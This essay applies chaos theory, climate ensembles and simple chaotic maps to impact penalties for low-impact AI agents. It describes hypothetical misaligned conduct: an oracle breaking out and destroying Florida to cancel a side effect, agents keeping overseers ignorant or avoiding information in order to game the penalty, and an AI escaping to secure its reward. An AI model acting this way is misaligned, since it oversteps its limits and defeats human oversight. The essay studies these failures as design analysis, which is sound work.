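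This solution is unsuitable for an agent, because an ensemble that no longer depends on its starting state can't show the agent's effect on that state. If a single act on the ocean set off a thirty-year drought, the settled distribution would be the same as before. The agent needs to compare ensembles that start from the state of the world when it acts, one with the act and one without. These give ex-ante odds, which depend on somebody's knowledge and so fail one of Werndl's requirements. That is less of a defect in an instruction, because the agent has to choose with limited knowledge anyway.

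The table applies each reading to three imaginary acts. It assumes that the system is transitive.

| What the agent must preserve | Butterfly-sized act | One-off act that causes a thirty-year drought | Lasting change in external conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies over infinite time | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changed |
| The record of the next 30 years | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| An ensemble that has forgotten its start | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changed |
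| An ensemble started when the agent acts | Practically unchanged after some weeks | Changed | Changed |

Only the last reading permits the butterfly and forbids the drought.

### Butterfly tests in climate models

Annan and Connolley report a test of the butterfly effect in HadAM3, a global model of the atmosphere. Two runs started with only one difference, a change of one part in $10^{15}$ in the pressure of a single grid box. For about 15 days a forecaster would hardly have noticed the difference. By about day 25, and certainly by day 60, the weather in the two runs was totally different.

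That is faster than expected from Lorenz's doubling time of three days. At that rate, the initial change of $10^{-10}$ pascals would take about 130 days to reach 1,000 pascals, roughly the pressure difference between unrelated weather maps. In the simulation, the disturbance first grew rapidly in small areas of tropical convection and then spread more slowly to larger weather systems.

*The Community Earth System Model (CESM) Large Ensemble Project* (Kay, Deser and colleagues, 2015) extended this kind of comparison from months to nearly two centuries. It describes 30 runs of a model that combines atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice. One run began in 1850, the other 29 branched off from it on 1 January 1920, and all continued to 2100. For 28 of the branches, the researchers changed only the starting air temperatures, by random amounts of about $10^{-14}$ degrees. For technical reasons, the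 remaining branch started with ocean temperatures shifted by one day. Every run had the same external conditions, which followed history until 2005 and a high-emissions scenario after that.

A change of $10^{-14}$ degrees is about the size of a computer's rounding errors. Warming the entire atmosphere by that much would take about 50 megajoules, roughly the energy in a litre and a half of petrol. A 100-megawatt data centre gives off that much heat in half a second. In *40 Earths* (Snider 2016), Clara Deser, one of the project's leaders, says "you could never measure it". The project had grown to 40 runs by then.

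Within weeks, the simulated atmospheres retained no trace of their starting states, and from then on each run had its own weather. But the global surface temperature rose by about 5 degrees between 1920 and 2100 in every run, with a spread of only 0.4 degrees. Kay and colleagues attribute the shared warming to the external conditions and the spread to variability within the climate system.

### Half a century of different weather

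Averaging over decades largely smooths out the effects of a rounding error for the whole globe, but not for individual regions. In the same 30 runs, winters on the East Coast of the United States warmed by about 3 degrees between 1979 and 2012 in one run and cooled by about 3 degrees in another. Much of Eurasia cooled by nearly 2 degrees in one run and warmed by about 3 in another.

Fifty years is also too short for the differences between runs to average out. *Forced and Internal Components of Winter Air Temperature Trends over North America* (Deser, Terray and Phillips, 2016) maps the trends from 1963 to 2012 in each run. Most runs warmed overall, but the size and pattern of the trends varied widely, and large regions cooled in some runs. Run 28 cooled in the northwest of the continent and warmed in the southeast, while run 19 did the reverse. The spatial correlation between each run's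 map and the observed map ranged from −0.7 to +0.7.

Most of the spread came from atmospheric circulation. Over 50 years, winds and pressure patterns can by chance bring more mild air to a region in one run and more cold air in another. Deser, Terray and Phillips estimate that these chance circulation trends account for about a third of the winter warming observed in North America over that period, and for more than half in parts of Canada and the United States.

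An earlier ensemble shows roughly how large the effect is for a whole country. *Projecting North American Climate over the Next 50 Years* (Deser, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) used 40 runs of an older model, CCSM3, for the period from 2010 to 2060. Winters in the contiguous United States warmed by between 0.8 and 3.4 degrees, depending on the run. The average over all runs, which estimates the effect of external conditions alone, was 2.1 degrees, so chance shifted the warming by up to 1.3 degrees in either direction. Summer rainfall fell by 0.18 millimetres a day in one run and rose by 0.44 in another.

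These runs started from the atmospheres of different days in December 1999 and January 2000, so they differed at the start by much more than rounding errors. That probably matters little for 50-year trends, since the atmosphere retains little trace of its starting state after a few weeks in either case. If the winter trends follow a bell curve, extremes of 1.3 degrees on either side of the average imply that two runs typically differ by about 0.7 degrees. An agent judged by the actual outcome would therefore seem to have warmed or cooled American winters by about that much just by being switched on.

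A disturbance the size of a rounding error can change a region's average weather over 50 years. If "climate" means that average, the popular claim that a butterfly can change the weather but not the climate is false. The claim can be true only if "climate" means the probability distribution from which each 50-year period is drawn.

### Whether the distribution stays the same

The large ensembles show clearly that records change. They give less direct evidence that the distribution stays the same, because the researchers did not compare ensembles with and without an extra disturbance. They did find that the contrasts between runs were unpredictable. Kay and colleagues say that nobody could have predicted from the differences in 1920 in which run the East Coast would warm and in which it would cool. If the starting differences carry no usable information about the trends, one more disturbance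 of the same size should only replace one draw from the distribution with another.

A comparison with a much longer simulation supports this. The project included a control run of more than 1,000 years with the external conditions of 1850. The researchers cut it into 34-year segments and measured how much the winter temperature trends varied among them. The variation was similar to that among the 30 runs, both for 1979 to 2012 and for 2013 to 2046, and statistically significant differences were rare. This is what one would expect if the odds of a given trend hardly depend on the atmosphere's starting state, because the segments began from very different states and the 30 runs from nearly identical ones. Kay and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for other variables, seasons or periods.

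The ocean is the main gap in this evidence. The deep ocean can retain the effects of its starting state for several thousand years, and all 30 runs began with essentially the same ocean. The ensemble therefore gives the odds for a world with that ocean in 1920, but doesn't show how much a different ocean would change them. The butterfly comparison still holds, because a rounding error in air temperature does not noticeably alter the ocean at first. An agent that acted on the ocean directly would need a separate test.

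It is also hard for an outside observer to confirm that a distribution is unchanged. Kay and colleagues looked for changes in heat waves between the 2010s and the 2040s. The increases were statistically significant nearly everywhere when they used all 30 runs, but in far fewer places when they used a single run. The real world has only one run, so someone who inspected the weather records after an agent had acted could easily miss a real change in the odds of heat waves, or blame the agent for a cold half-century that happened by chance.

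## Why one small disturbance barely changes later odds

Climate ensembles provide evidence that a tiny disturbance leaves the odds of later weather unchanged, but they cannot prove it. This has been proved for some much simpler chaotic systems, and the proof also explains how a butterfly can affect whether a storm occurs without changing the storm's probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) describes the butterfly effect by comparing two worlds that initially differ only in the butterfly, with a tornado later occurring in just one of them. This comparison is about what would have happened otherwise and doesn't involve probability. The philosopher Brett Park, in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, argues that in a chaotic system the later tornado is equally probable whether or not the butterfly flaps.

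Philosophers know well that one event can make another more probable without the second depending on the first. A rooster's crow makes an imminent sunrise more probable, but silencing the rooster would not delay the sunrise. Park finds no well-studied examples of the reverse, in which one event depends on another but its probability stays the same, although he expects such cases to be the norm in chaotic systems over long periods.

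### The doubling map

The doubling map is one of the simplest chaotic systems. Its state is a number $x$ from 0 up to 1, which marks a position on a circle of circumference 1. Each step doubles the number and drops any whole part:

$$x \to 2x \bmod 1.$$

For example, 0.3 goes to 0.6, then to 0.2, then to 0.4. The distance between two nearby states doubles at every step, so the Lyapunov exponent is $\ln 2$.

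An observer who knows the starting state to within $2^{-20}$, about a millionth of the circle, can represent it by an ensemble spread evenly over an arc of that length. Suppose an agent nudges the state by $2^{-28}/3$, about a billionth of the circle. This moves the arc by 1/768 of its length, so the ensembles with and without the nudge overlap almost entirely. The total variation distance between them is 1/768, or about 0.0013.

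Each step doubles both the length of the arc and the shift, so the total variation distance stays at 0.0013 for 19 steps. The twentieth step stretches each arc exactly once around the circle, so both ensembles then cover the circle evenly and the distance between them is zero from then on.

The individual trajectories are still separating at this point. A state and its nudged copy are 1/768 of the circle apart after 20 steps and a third of the circle apart after 28. They stay a third apart forever, because doubling a third gives two thirds, which is a third of the circle in the other direction.

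Suppose a storm occurs whenever the state is in the first tenth of the circle at step 28. The probability of a storm is 10 percent with or without the nudge. But the nudged and unnudged states are a third of the circle apart at that step, so they cannot both be in that tenth. Out of 1,000 copies, the nudge therefore prevents a storm in all of the roughly 100 that would have had one, and causes a storm in about 100 others. Lorenz remarked that a flap of a butterfly's wings can prevent a tornado as well as cause one, and in this system the two effects are equally likely.

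The result does not rely on the ensemble having sharp ends. After $n$ steps, $2^n$ evenly spaced starting points all arrive at the same place, so the density of copies there is an average over those points:

$$\rho_n(x) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{k=0}^{2^n-1} \rho_0\!\left(\frac{x+k}{2^n}\right).$$

As $n$ grows, the points sample the starting density $\rho_0$ more finely, and the average approaches 1 everywhere. If the starting ensemble is a bell curve with a standard deviation of $2^{-20}$, the density after 20 steps is within about five parts in a billion of an even spread.

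Written in binary, $x$ is a string of 0s and 1s after the point, and each doubling removes the first digit. After 20 steps, the 20 digits the observer knew at the start are gone. For an observer who knew 40 digits, the nudge would change the odds until step 40, so it matters whose probabilities the agent has to preserve.

### Mixing and the physical measure

The doubling map is mixing, which means that any smooth starting distribution spreads until it matches one fixed distribution. If $A$ is an event at the start and $B$ an event at time $t$, then

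$$\lim_{t \to \infty} P(B_t \mid A_0) = P(B).$$

Park compares this to a drop of ink in a glass of water, which spreads through the whole glass wherever it lands. The probability on the right comes from the physical measure, the distribution that also gives the long-run frequencies for typical starting states. For the doubling map, this distribution is uniform, so a typical trajectory spends a tenth of its time in each tenth of the circle.

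Some starting states are not typical, but a state picked at random has zero probability of being one of them. The state 1/3 jumps to 2/3 and back forever, so it never enters the first tenth. Any number with finitely many binary digits eventually reaches 0 and stays there. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 53 binary digits, so a program that simulates the doubling map directly gets stuck at 0.

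In a system with friction, such as Lorenz's three-variable model, the physical measure covers only the attractor and is often uneven. Park notes that when external conditions vary, as they do for the atmosphere, ensembles converge on a distribution that changes over time. The odds of a tornado differ between May and January, but a butterfly's flap in the distant past does not affect either.

Mixing is a stronger property than having stable long-run frequencies. A frictionless pendulum spends a fixed share of its time in each part of its swing, whenever it starts. Delaying it by a quarter of a swing leaves those shares the same but changes where it will be at almost every later moment. Anyone who knew its timing could calculate the difference a year ahead, so the delay permanently changes the ex-ante odds of finding the pendulum in a given place at a given time. The statistical reply therefore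 covers the odds of particular later events only if the system is mixing.

In one respect the doubling map makes forgetting look easier than it is. It discards a digit at every step, whereas the exact laws of motion of an isolated classical system discard nothing. The baker's map is a two-variable version that keeps the lost digits:

$$(x, y) \to \begin{cases} (2x,\; y/2) & \text{if } x < 1/2, \\ (2x-1,\; (y+1)/2) & \text{if } x \ge 1/2. \end{cases}$$

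The first variable behaves exactly as in the doubling map, and each digit that $x$ loses becomes the first digit of $y$. Every state has exactly one predecessor, so if the total variation distance between two ensembles starts at 0.0013, it stays at 0.0013 and they never merge.

Mixing is still possible because the event that distinguishes the two ensembles becomes more intricate with time, and after many steps it consists of a huge number of very thin strips. The probability of any event fixed in advance, such as "$x$ is in the first tenth", becomes the same in both ensembles. Because a distinguishing event still exists, an impact penalty based on the total variation distance between exact states would always count an old disturbance, however chaotic the world. Chaos reduces the penalty only if designers coarse-grain the states first.

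### Different ways to flap

Park holds the rest of the atmosphere fixed in its exact state, which he calls $k$, so that only the butterfly differs. "The butterfly flaps" still covers many slightly different movements, and "the butterfly does not flap" covers many ways of sitting still. Each exact version leads either to a tornado or to none. Park pictures the two ranges of possibilities as cookies, with sprinkles marking the versions that lead to a tornado. The sprinkles are tiny, numerous and scattered in the same proportion over both cookies, so

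$$P(\text{Tornado}_t \mid \text{Flap}_0, k) \approx P(\text{Tornado}) \approx P(\text{Tornado} \mid \neg\text{Flap}_0, k).$$

In the doubling map, the starting arc of length $2^{-20}$ contains 256 separate stripes that lead to a storm at step 28, and more than a million that lead to a storm at step 40. The stripes between them, which lead to no storm, are nine times as wide. To make storms more likely, an ensemble would have to be denser on the storm stripes than on their immediate neighbours, repeatedly along the arc. Any distribution that varies smoothly along the arc gives a storm probability of about 10 percent.

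Henri Poincaré used this idea, now called the method of arbitrary functions, to explain why roulette wheels are fair without knowing how croupiers spin them. Picture a wheel with 36 pockets, alternately red and black, each $w = 1/36$ of a turn wide. The distance the ball travels has some probability density, and $V$ is the total amount by which that density rises and falls. Neighbouring red and black pockets receive nearly equal probability unless the density changes a lot between them. Adding up the differences gives

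$$\left| P(\text{red}) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right| \le \tfrac{1}{2} w V.$$

If the distance has a triangular distribution spanning ten turns, the density peaks at 0.2 per turn and $V$ is 0.4. The chance of red is then within 0.6 percentage points of one half, however strong the average spin is. In a chaotic system the stripes get narrower over time, so the bound keeps tightening.

Changing the flap is therefore like rolling the dice again for the whole future. The chance of a tornado in one small area at one particular time is close to zero, so a tornado that did occur would almost certainly not have occurred if the butterfly had not flapped. The same is true of any rare event far enough in the future. By contrast, sunshine in the Mojave Desert would probably have occurred anyway, although some ways of flapping would have prevented it. The objection to low-impact agents is therefore right that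 an agent changes nearly all the rare particular events that follow, but by Park's argument this is compatible with unchanged probabilities.

An act can also leave an event's probability unchanged because the event does not depend on the act at all. If John sneezes in London moments before a tornado touches down in Texas, no variation in the sneeze could stop the tornado. Equal probabilities alone do not show whether a case is like John's sneeze or like the butterfly, and an impact penalty that compares probabilities is zero for both.

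The philosopher Barry Loewer wrote in 2023 that a butterfly's flap off the coast of Africa "can make a difference to the probability" of a Caribbean storm. Park considers this a misreading of chaos. Loewer's claim would be true of one exact movement in one exact atmosphere, because together they determine whether the storm occurs and so make its probability 0 or 1. It would also be true before the ensembles have had time to spread. But it conflicts with mixing if it is about whether the butterfly flaps at all, weeks or months before the storm.

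Loewer and Park also disagree about what to hold fixed. Loewer suggests fixing only the large-scale features of the background. Park objects with the example of a tornado on a planet too remote for the butterfly to affect in time. If we rerun that planet's weather from approximate conditions, the tornado will almost certainly not appear, and we would wrongly conclude that it depended on the flap. Fixing the exact state avoids this mistake. The choice matters much less for the statistical reply, because under either rule the tornado's long-range probability is the same with and without the flap.

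Park acknowledges that fixing the exact background creates a technical difficulty. Mixing guarantees that an ensemble spreads out if it varies in every direction, but this ensemble varies only in the details of the flap. In the baker's map, for example, an ensemble that varies only in $y$ shrinks by half at every step. Park answers that the butterfly effect rules this case out, because differences confined to shrinking directions could never change the weather.

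That answer does not cover two ensembles with slightly different values of $x$, each of which varies only in $y$. The difference in $x$ eventually leads to completely different states, but neither ensemble spreads, so the odds change completely as well. Independence requires the differences *within* each ensemble to grow, and Park relies on the coupling between variables in real systems to make this happen. He simulated Lorenz's three-variable model from a line of starting states that differed in only one variable, and the line spread over the whole attractor. The counterexample therefore looks artificial for the atmosphere, although a three-variable simulation cannot prove that it is.

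### The sneeze and the hurricane

The same question came up in the debate about AI in 2012, in the comments on Armstrong's post *The mathematics of reduced impact*. Yudkowsky imagined an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. A researcher asks it whether a computer program will ever halt. The oracle says yes, and seeing the answer makes the researcher sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. Because its instructions are to leave the world as it would otherwise have been, the oracle breaks out and destroys Florida, imitating a hurricane as closely as it can.

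The reply is almost certainly by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, since another commenter calls its author Paul and the post thanks Christiano for his help. He argued that the sneeze may well be causally connected to the hurricane without changing its probability. He suggested modeling the hurricane as the XOR of a million events. The XOR of a list of 0s and 1s is 1 if the list contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Flipping any one entry flips the result, but someone who is unsure about enough of the other entries learns almost nothing about the result from knowing that one.

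The size of the remaining effect follows from a short calculation. Let the other inputs be independent, and let input $i$ be 1 with probability $p_i$. Replace every 0 by $+1$ and every 1 by $-1$. The XOR then becomes a product, and the average value of each factor is $1 - 2p_i$. Because the inputs are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages. If the sneeze counts as a 1 and its absence as a 0, this gives

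$$P(\text{hurricane} \mid \text{sneeze}) - P(\text{hurricane} \mid \text{no sneeze}) = \prod_i (1 - 2p_i).$$

Suppose there are 1,000 other inputs, and the oracle's best guess for each is 0, with a 1 percent chance of being wrong. Each factor is then 0.98, and their product is $0.98^{1000}$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{-9}$. Learning about the sneeze changes the probability of the hurricane by about 2 in a billion. With only 10 other inputs, the product is about 0.82, and learning about the sneeze raises the probability from about 9 percent to about 91 percent. If even one input is a fair coin toss, its factor is zero, and learning about the sneeze doesn't change the probability.

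Christiano said that the sneeze is informative only to someone with nearly perfect information about nearly all the other inputs. A commenter called wedrifid replied that any information at all about every one of them is enough. This is correct, because the product in the formula is nonzero whenever no $p_i$ equals one half. Christiano answered, also correctly, that the effect falls exponentially with the number of poorly known inputs and soon becomes negligible. To shift the odds by 10 percentage points, an oracle would have to guess each of 1,000 inputs with an error rate of about 0.1 percent. With a billion inputs, the error rate would have to be about one in a billion.

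Wedrifid also objected that a "background probability" only reflects someone's ignorance, since the actual state of the world determines whether the hurricane comes. Christiano preferred to discuss quantum events, which he treated as random, but he did not think the argument depended on them. The penalty uses the AI's own beliefs, and an AI with limited computing power is uncertain even in a deterministic world. He cited Yao's XOR lemma from computer science. Roughly, if no efficient method can reliably predict certain individual bits, then no efficient method can predict the XOR of many of them much better than chance.

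The million-way XOR is a simplified model of a real hurricane, whose probability in a given place is far below one half. The model can produce a low probability by requiring several XORs to come out as 1. If a hurricane requires seven, each with its own large set of uncertain inputs, its probability is 1/128 with or without the sneeze. The more important assumption is that the inputs combine by XOR, but Christiano said that a weaker assumption would do, as long as the hurricane is sufficiently sensitive to many different inputs.

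A vote shows why this condition is necessary. In an election with 1,001 voters who each toss a fair coin, one vote decides the result only if the other 1,000 tie, which happens about 2.5 percent of the time. But a vote for Alice always pushes the result toward her, so changing one vote from Bob to Alice raises her chance of winning from 48.7 percent to 51.3 percent. In an XOR of fair coin tosses, changing any one input always changes the result but doesn't shift the odds. The sneeze argument works for systems in which the direction of an effect depends on countless other details, as in chaotic weather, but fails where small contributions add up, as in an election.

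The post *Does butterfly affect?* reaches a similar conclusion for a chaotic system that constantly receives small random disturbances. It proposes comparing whole ensembles and argues that a single flap will typically not stand out. A commenter defends the butterfly's causal role with a model similar to Christiano's, in which one adds up many numbers and checks whether the total is odd or even. The commenter argues that changing one number and nothing else really would have changed the result. This is compatible with the post, which is about odds rather than what would have happened in a particular case.

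Christiano's XOR model and Park's argument seem to conflict when the whole background is known. In the model, the sneeze then determines whether the hurricane happens, whereas Park finds that the flap still leaves the tornado's odds unchanged. They differ because the model treats the sneeze as a single 0 or 1. A real sneeze has an exact force, direction and timing, which after enough time act like many additional uncertain inputs.

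### Consequences that do not wash out

Wedrifid then described a case without any chaos. The program in the researcher's question is built so that a proof that it halts also proves a mathematical theorem. Only the oracle realises that this theorem will lead to new applied physics, and then to a new way of producing energy. The oracle can foresee, from what it knows about people and economies, that saying yes will lead to one of a few very different futures. Refusing to answer may be even worse, because silence would reveal how important the answer is.

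Yudkowsky congratulated wedrifid and argued that one predictable chain of this kind is enough to show that not every consequence will average out. In the example he would have given, the oracle's answer predictably causes a researcher to leave their partner, and the oracle goes to great lengths to reunite the couple. Because the oracle expects the break-up, a comparison of probabilities detects it, and the oracle again has an incentive to cancel side effects. In the Florida story, by contrast, the oracle cannot foresee what the sneeze does to the hurricane, so it has no change in the odds to cancel.

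Christiano did not claim that his argument covered such cases. His answer about electrical activity inside the computer was that "such effects are small if they are chaotic". He handled predictable effects differently. As in Armstrong and Levinstein's later design, his AI sits in a sealed box and a random event can block it, but his penalty compares the blocked and unblocked cases only over the next hour. After thirty minutes the operators destroy everything in the box except the stored answer, which they read after the hour ends. The penalty therefore does not count the answer's effects on physics or couples.

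Yudkowsky asked whether the safety of this design came entirely from the time limit, the short answer and the destruction of the computer. Christiano replied that the penalty would still discourage the AI from breaking out and killing everyone to secure its reward. He doubted that anyone could stop the AI from choosing a harmful answer, and said he had stayed in the debate only to show that butterfly effects from shuffling electrons are not a serious obstacle. The mathematics supports that narrow claim, but it gives no protection against effects the agent can predict, including most of the effects people would build an agent to produce.

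Small physical effects can also persist and grow in a chaotic system. On a frictionless table with billiard balls 6 centimetres wide and about 60 centimetres apart, a small error in the direction of a shot grows roughly tenfold with each collision, so an error of a millionth of a radian grows to about one radian after six collisions. Gas molecules are even more sensitive. Park cites a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry about two oxygen atoms colliding in a closed container. It found that the gravity of one electron at the edge of the observable universe noticeably changes where the atoms meet by their 56th collision.

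The total energy of the balls behaves differently. Collisions pass energy from ball to ball but never change the total, so an error in the total neither grows nor fades. An ensemble spreads only over arrangements that share its total energy, so a single disturbance that changes the total changes the later odds permanently. If an agent taps one ball and adds 1 percent to the total energy, the balls will move about 0.5 percent faster on average and collide about 0.5 percent more often.

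The same is true of any quantity that the motion preserves, such as the number of balls or the size of the table. A few such quantities are often the only early information that helps predict the distant future. For a gas in a sealed, insulated container, the energy, volume and number of molecules are enough to predict the pressure and temperature long after the positions of the molecules can no longer be predicted. Unlike this gas, the atmosphere constantly takes in energy from the sun and radiates it back to space, so a small burst of extra heat eventually leaves. But lasting changes, such as a higher concentration of carbon dioxide, shift the distribution, and so can a push that moves a system from one attractor to another.

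Living things and institutions also preserve information, though less strictly than physics preserves energy. Cells copy genes and correct most of the errors, and people lock their doors and enforce property rights. An agent that warms a room by a fraction of a degree disturbs the weather in ways nobody can predict, but if it edits a gene in a crop or changes the name on a title deed, others may go on copying and protecting the change, which can alter the odds of later events for generations.

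## Whose probabilities must stay the same

An act can change the odds of an event for one person and leave them unchanged for another. An agent that edits a crop's genes may know that the next harvest will fail, while the farmer, who doesn't know about the edit, gives a good harvest the same odds as before. An instruction to leave probabilities unchanged must therefore specify whose probabilities, or use a kind of probability that doesn't depend on what anyone knows. The main candidates are the agent's forecast, its human overseer's forecast, the forecast of an ideal reasoner with the agent's data, and physical chance.

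### What each choice would permit

Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty uses the agent's own forecast. Under the statistical reply, the agent must then avoid acts that it expects to change the odds of outside events. It can calculate this without help, but which acts are forbidden depends on how much it knows. An agent that foresees nothing may do anything. If an agent knew the exact state of the world and could calculate its future, it would give every event a probability of 0 or 1. Almost any act would switch some of those values, so the original butterfly objection would apply again.

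If the overseer's forecast counts, the agent has to leave the overseer's expectations unchanged, which the overseer can check. But suppose an agent releases a chemical over a mountain range to cause a flood downstream, and the overseer knows about the release but not that the chemical makes clouds rain. The overseer's estimate of the chance of a flood stays the same, so the instruction permits the agent to cause the flood and also gives it a reason to keep its overseer ignorant.

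An ideal reasoner, like Armstrong's ideal estimator, has unlimited computing power. If its probabilities are the ones that must stay the same, the agent cannot excuse a harmful act by failing to think it through. Nobody can run such a reasoner, so the agent has to guess what it would conclude. How much better it would predict than the agent depends on the subject. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) contrasts chess, where computers have far surpassed people, with pinball, where no intelligence can plan beyond a few bounces because small errors grow too quickly. For the same reason, an ideal reasoner would predict the weather on a particular day next year little better than a good forecaster would, though it might predict the side effects of a new drug much better.

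Physical chance would be a feature of the world, independent of anyone's beliefs. In a deterministic world, however, every chance is 0 or 1, and any agent that acts changes some of them. Physical chance therefore supports the statistical reply only if some definition gives it values between 0 and 1.

### One nudge, two observers

In the doubling map, the effect of a nudge on an observer's probabilities depends on how precisely the observer knows the state. For an observer who knows the state to within $2^{-20}$, a nudge of $2^{-28}/3$ leaves the chance of a storm at step 28 at 10 percent. If a second observer knows the state to within $2^{-40}$, the same nudge is about 1,365 times as long as the arc of states that this observer considers possible. The arcs with and without the nudge therefore do not overlap, and the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1.

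Each step doubles the length of both arcs. At step 28 each covers only 1/4096 of the circle, and their starting points are a third of the circle apart. The second observer can therefore nearly always tell whether a storm will occur in each case. If the nudge prevents a storm, the storm's probability for this observer falls from 1 to 0. At step 38 each arc covers a quarter of the circle, so they still don't meet. They overlap at step 39, when each covers half the circle, and at step 40 each covers all of it.

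The table gives the total variation distance between the ensembles with and without the nudge.

| Step | Observer who knows the state to within $2^{-20}$ | Observer who knows the state to within $2^{-40}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 19 | 0.0013 | 1 |
| 20 to 38 | 0 | 1 |
| 39 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 40 onwards | 0 | 0 |

A nudge changes the odds only for observers whose uncertainty is not much larger than the nudge, and only until their prediction horizon. In the doubling map, the initial distance between an observer's probability distributions with and without the nudge is the size of the nudge divided by the length of the observer's arc of uncertainty, up to a maximum of 1. If the arc is 100 times as long as the nudge, the initial distance is 0.01.

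The size of the uncertainty matters even in systems that are not mixing. Running two ensembles forward under the same rules cannot increase the total variation distance between them, so the initial distance limits how much the probability of any later event can change.

*What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) used a weather model with over 900 million grid points. Suppose a forecaster knows the temperature at each point with an independent error of about a tenth of a degree, and an agent warms every point by $10^{-14}$ degrees. The total variation distance is then roughly one in a billion, so the warming cannot change this forecaster's probability of any later weather event by more than that. Real errors are not independent, so the forecaster might know some combinations of temperatures much more precisely than any single one, which could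 raise the figure.

### Unknown victims and unknown harm

Arbital's example of an agent that releases poison on unknown victims can involve two different kinds of ignorance, one about who will be harmed and the other about whether harm will increase.

Suppose a poison in a reservoir will kill 100 of the 100,000 people who drink from it, and nobody can tell which. Each person's risk of death rises by only 0.1 percentage points, but the probability that the poison kills somebody rises from almost 0 to almost 1. A penalty on changed probabilities reflects this second increase if the total number of fatal poisonings is one of its variables. If the designers gave each resident a separate variable and counted only the largest change in probability, the penalty would be only 0.001.

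An agent may also be unsure whether a substance is poisonous. If it puts the chance at 1 percent, releasing the substance raises the probability of poisonings by 1 percentage point. Suppose the agent can test the substance first. If it released the substance whatever the result, the increase would be 0 in 99 cases out of 100 and 100 percentage points in the remaining case, so the average would still be 1 percentage point. But the agent can decide not to release the substance after a bad result, which gives it a reason to run the test.

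The incentive reverses when an act could push the odds either way. Suppose Alice and Bob are equally likely to have won an election, and an agent swaps the labels on their sealed ballot boxes before anyone counts the votes. If the agent does not look inside, it gives Alice a 50 percent chance of winning with or without the swap, so the penalty is zero. If it looks first, the swap changes her chance from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1, and the penalty is as large as possible. More generally, let $A$ be an event and $I$ any information that the agent could gather before it acts. Then

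$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big|P(A \mid \text{act}, I) - P(A \mid \text{null}, I)\big|\Big] \;\ge\; \big|P(A \mid \text{act}) - P(A \mid \text{null})\big|.$$

Learning more can never lower the expected penalty for a given act, and it raises that expected penalty if the information could reveal effects in either direction. An agent that wanted to swap the labels would therefore prefer to avoid that information. Designers could prevent this if they thought to add a variable for whether the candidate with more votes wins.

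The poison objection is strongest when it has never occurred to the agent that the substance could be toxic. The agent's forecast then does not change, so a penalty based on it permits the release. An ideal reasoner might infer the danger from the molecule's structure, and an overseer trained in toxicology might recognise it. If nobody has the relevant data, no forecast changes, even though the physical chance of poisonings rises.

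### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

Zhang and colleagues estimated how much better data could extend weather forecasts. They ran a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, ten copies at a time, for 20 days from each of six starting dates. The starting states differed by as much as forecasters' actual uncertainty about the atmosphere in one set of runs, and by a tenth of that in another.

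Forecasts for the middle latitudes are now useful for about 10 days, up from 7 days three decades ago. Zhang and colleagues found that reducing the initial uncertainty by 90% would add at most 5 days, and much less for small-scale events such as thunderstorms. In one of their examples, a cold spell in northern Europe in January 2016, the 15-day forecasts were almost indistinguishable from random samples of the weather at that time of year, even with the smaller uncertainty.

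If errors always doubled every three days, a tenfold improvement in the data would add about 10 days. The smaller gain fits the view that small errors grow faster than large ones. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the method. Sun and colleagues (2020) answered in their *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* that model errors do not matter for a limit that would remain even with a perfect model. This answers the criticism only in part, because researchers have to estimate that limit with imperfect models.

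The limit may be absolute, because errors in finer details take less time to spread. In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, the climate physicist Tim Palmer (2024) gives an example in which even infinitely small grid boxes extend a model's forecasts only from seven days to 14. In the doubling map, by contrast, knowing one more binary digit of the starting value always extends the forecast by one step.

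Palmer calls this a singular limit because any uncertainty, however small, makes prediction fail after a fixed time, whereas a perfectly known state might allow prediction forever. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, have this property. If the atmosphere does, the agent, the overseer and the ideal reasoner should give nearly the same odds for day-to-day weather beyond that time, provided they agree about slower influences such as the season and the ocean. The choice between them would then matter mainly for the next few weeks of weather and for events that are not chaotic.

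Other systems have very different horizons. According to AI Impacts, small errors in chaotic brain activity typically grow substantially in less than a second, so even the best possible copy of a brain would soon behave differently from the original in some ways. In the slow flow of the Earth's mantle, if it is chaotic at all, such growth probably takes at least 100,000 years. An agent's nudge could therefore stop affecting the odds of someone's next stray thought almost at once but have a predictable effect on the mantle for millennia.

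### Forecasts from machine-learned models

An AI agent might get its probabilities from a weather model that learned from past weather instead of solving the equations of motion. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) tested one such model, Pangu-Weather, with starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. Such small differences grow very quickly in physics-based models, but they grew slowly in Pangu-Weather, and the researchers found no sign of a butterfly effect.

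Three years later, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) extended the test to six machine-learned models. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early growth, but it came from numerical noise, and the results of certain models depended on the type of processor they ran on.

In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) report a similar weakness in four models that produce whole ensembles. Their evidence is more limited because three of the models began with about as much small-scale spread as the physics-based ensemble, which left little room for growth. The fourth, NeuralGCM-ENS, started with less than a tenth as much. Its small-scale spread should have caught up quickly but shrank for the first few hours.

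The training data may explain the failure. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained AI models on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. When the training data left out the fast variables and used long time steps, errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. These models forecast the slow variables well but had no butterfly effect. Models trained on complete data showed something like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts were about seven times less accurate.

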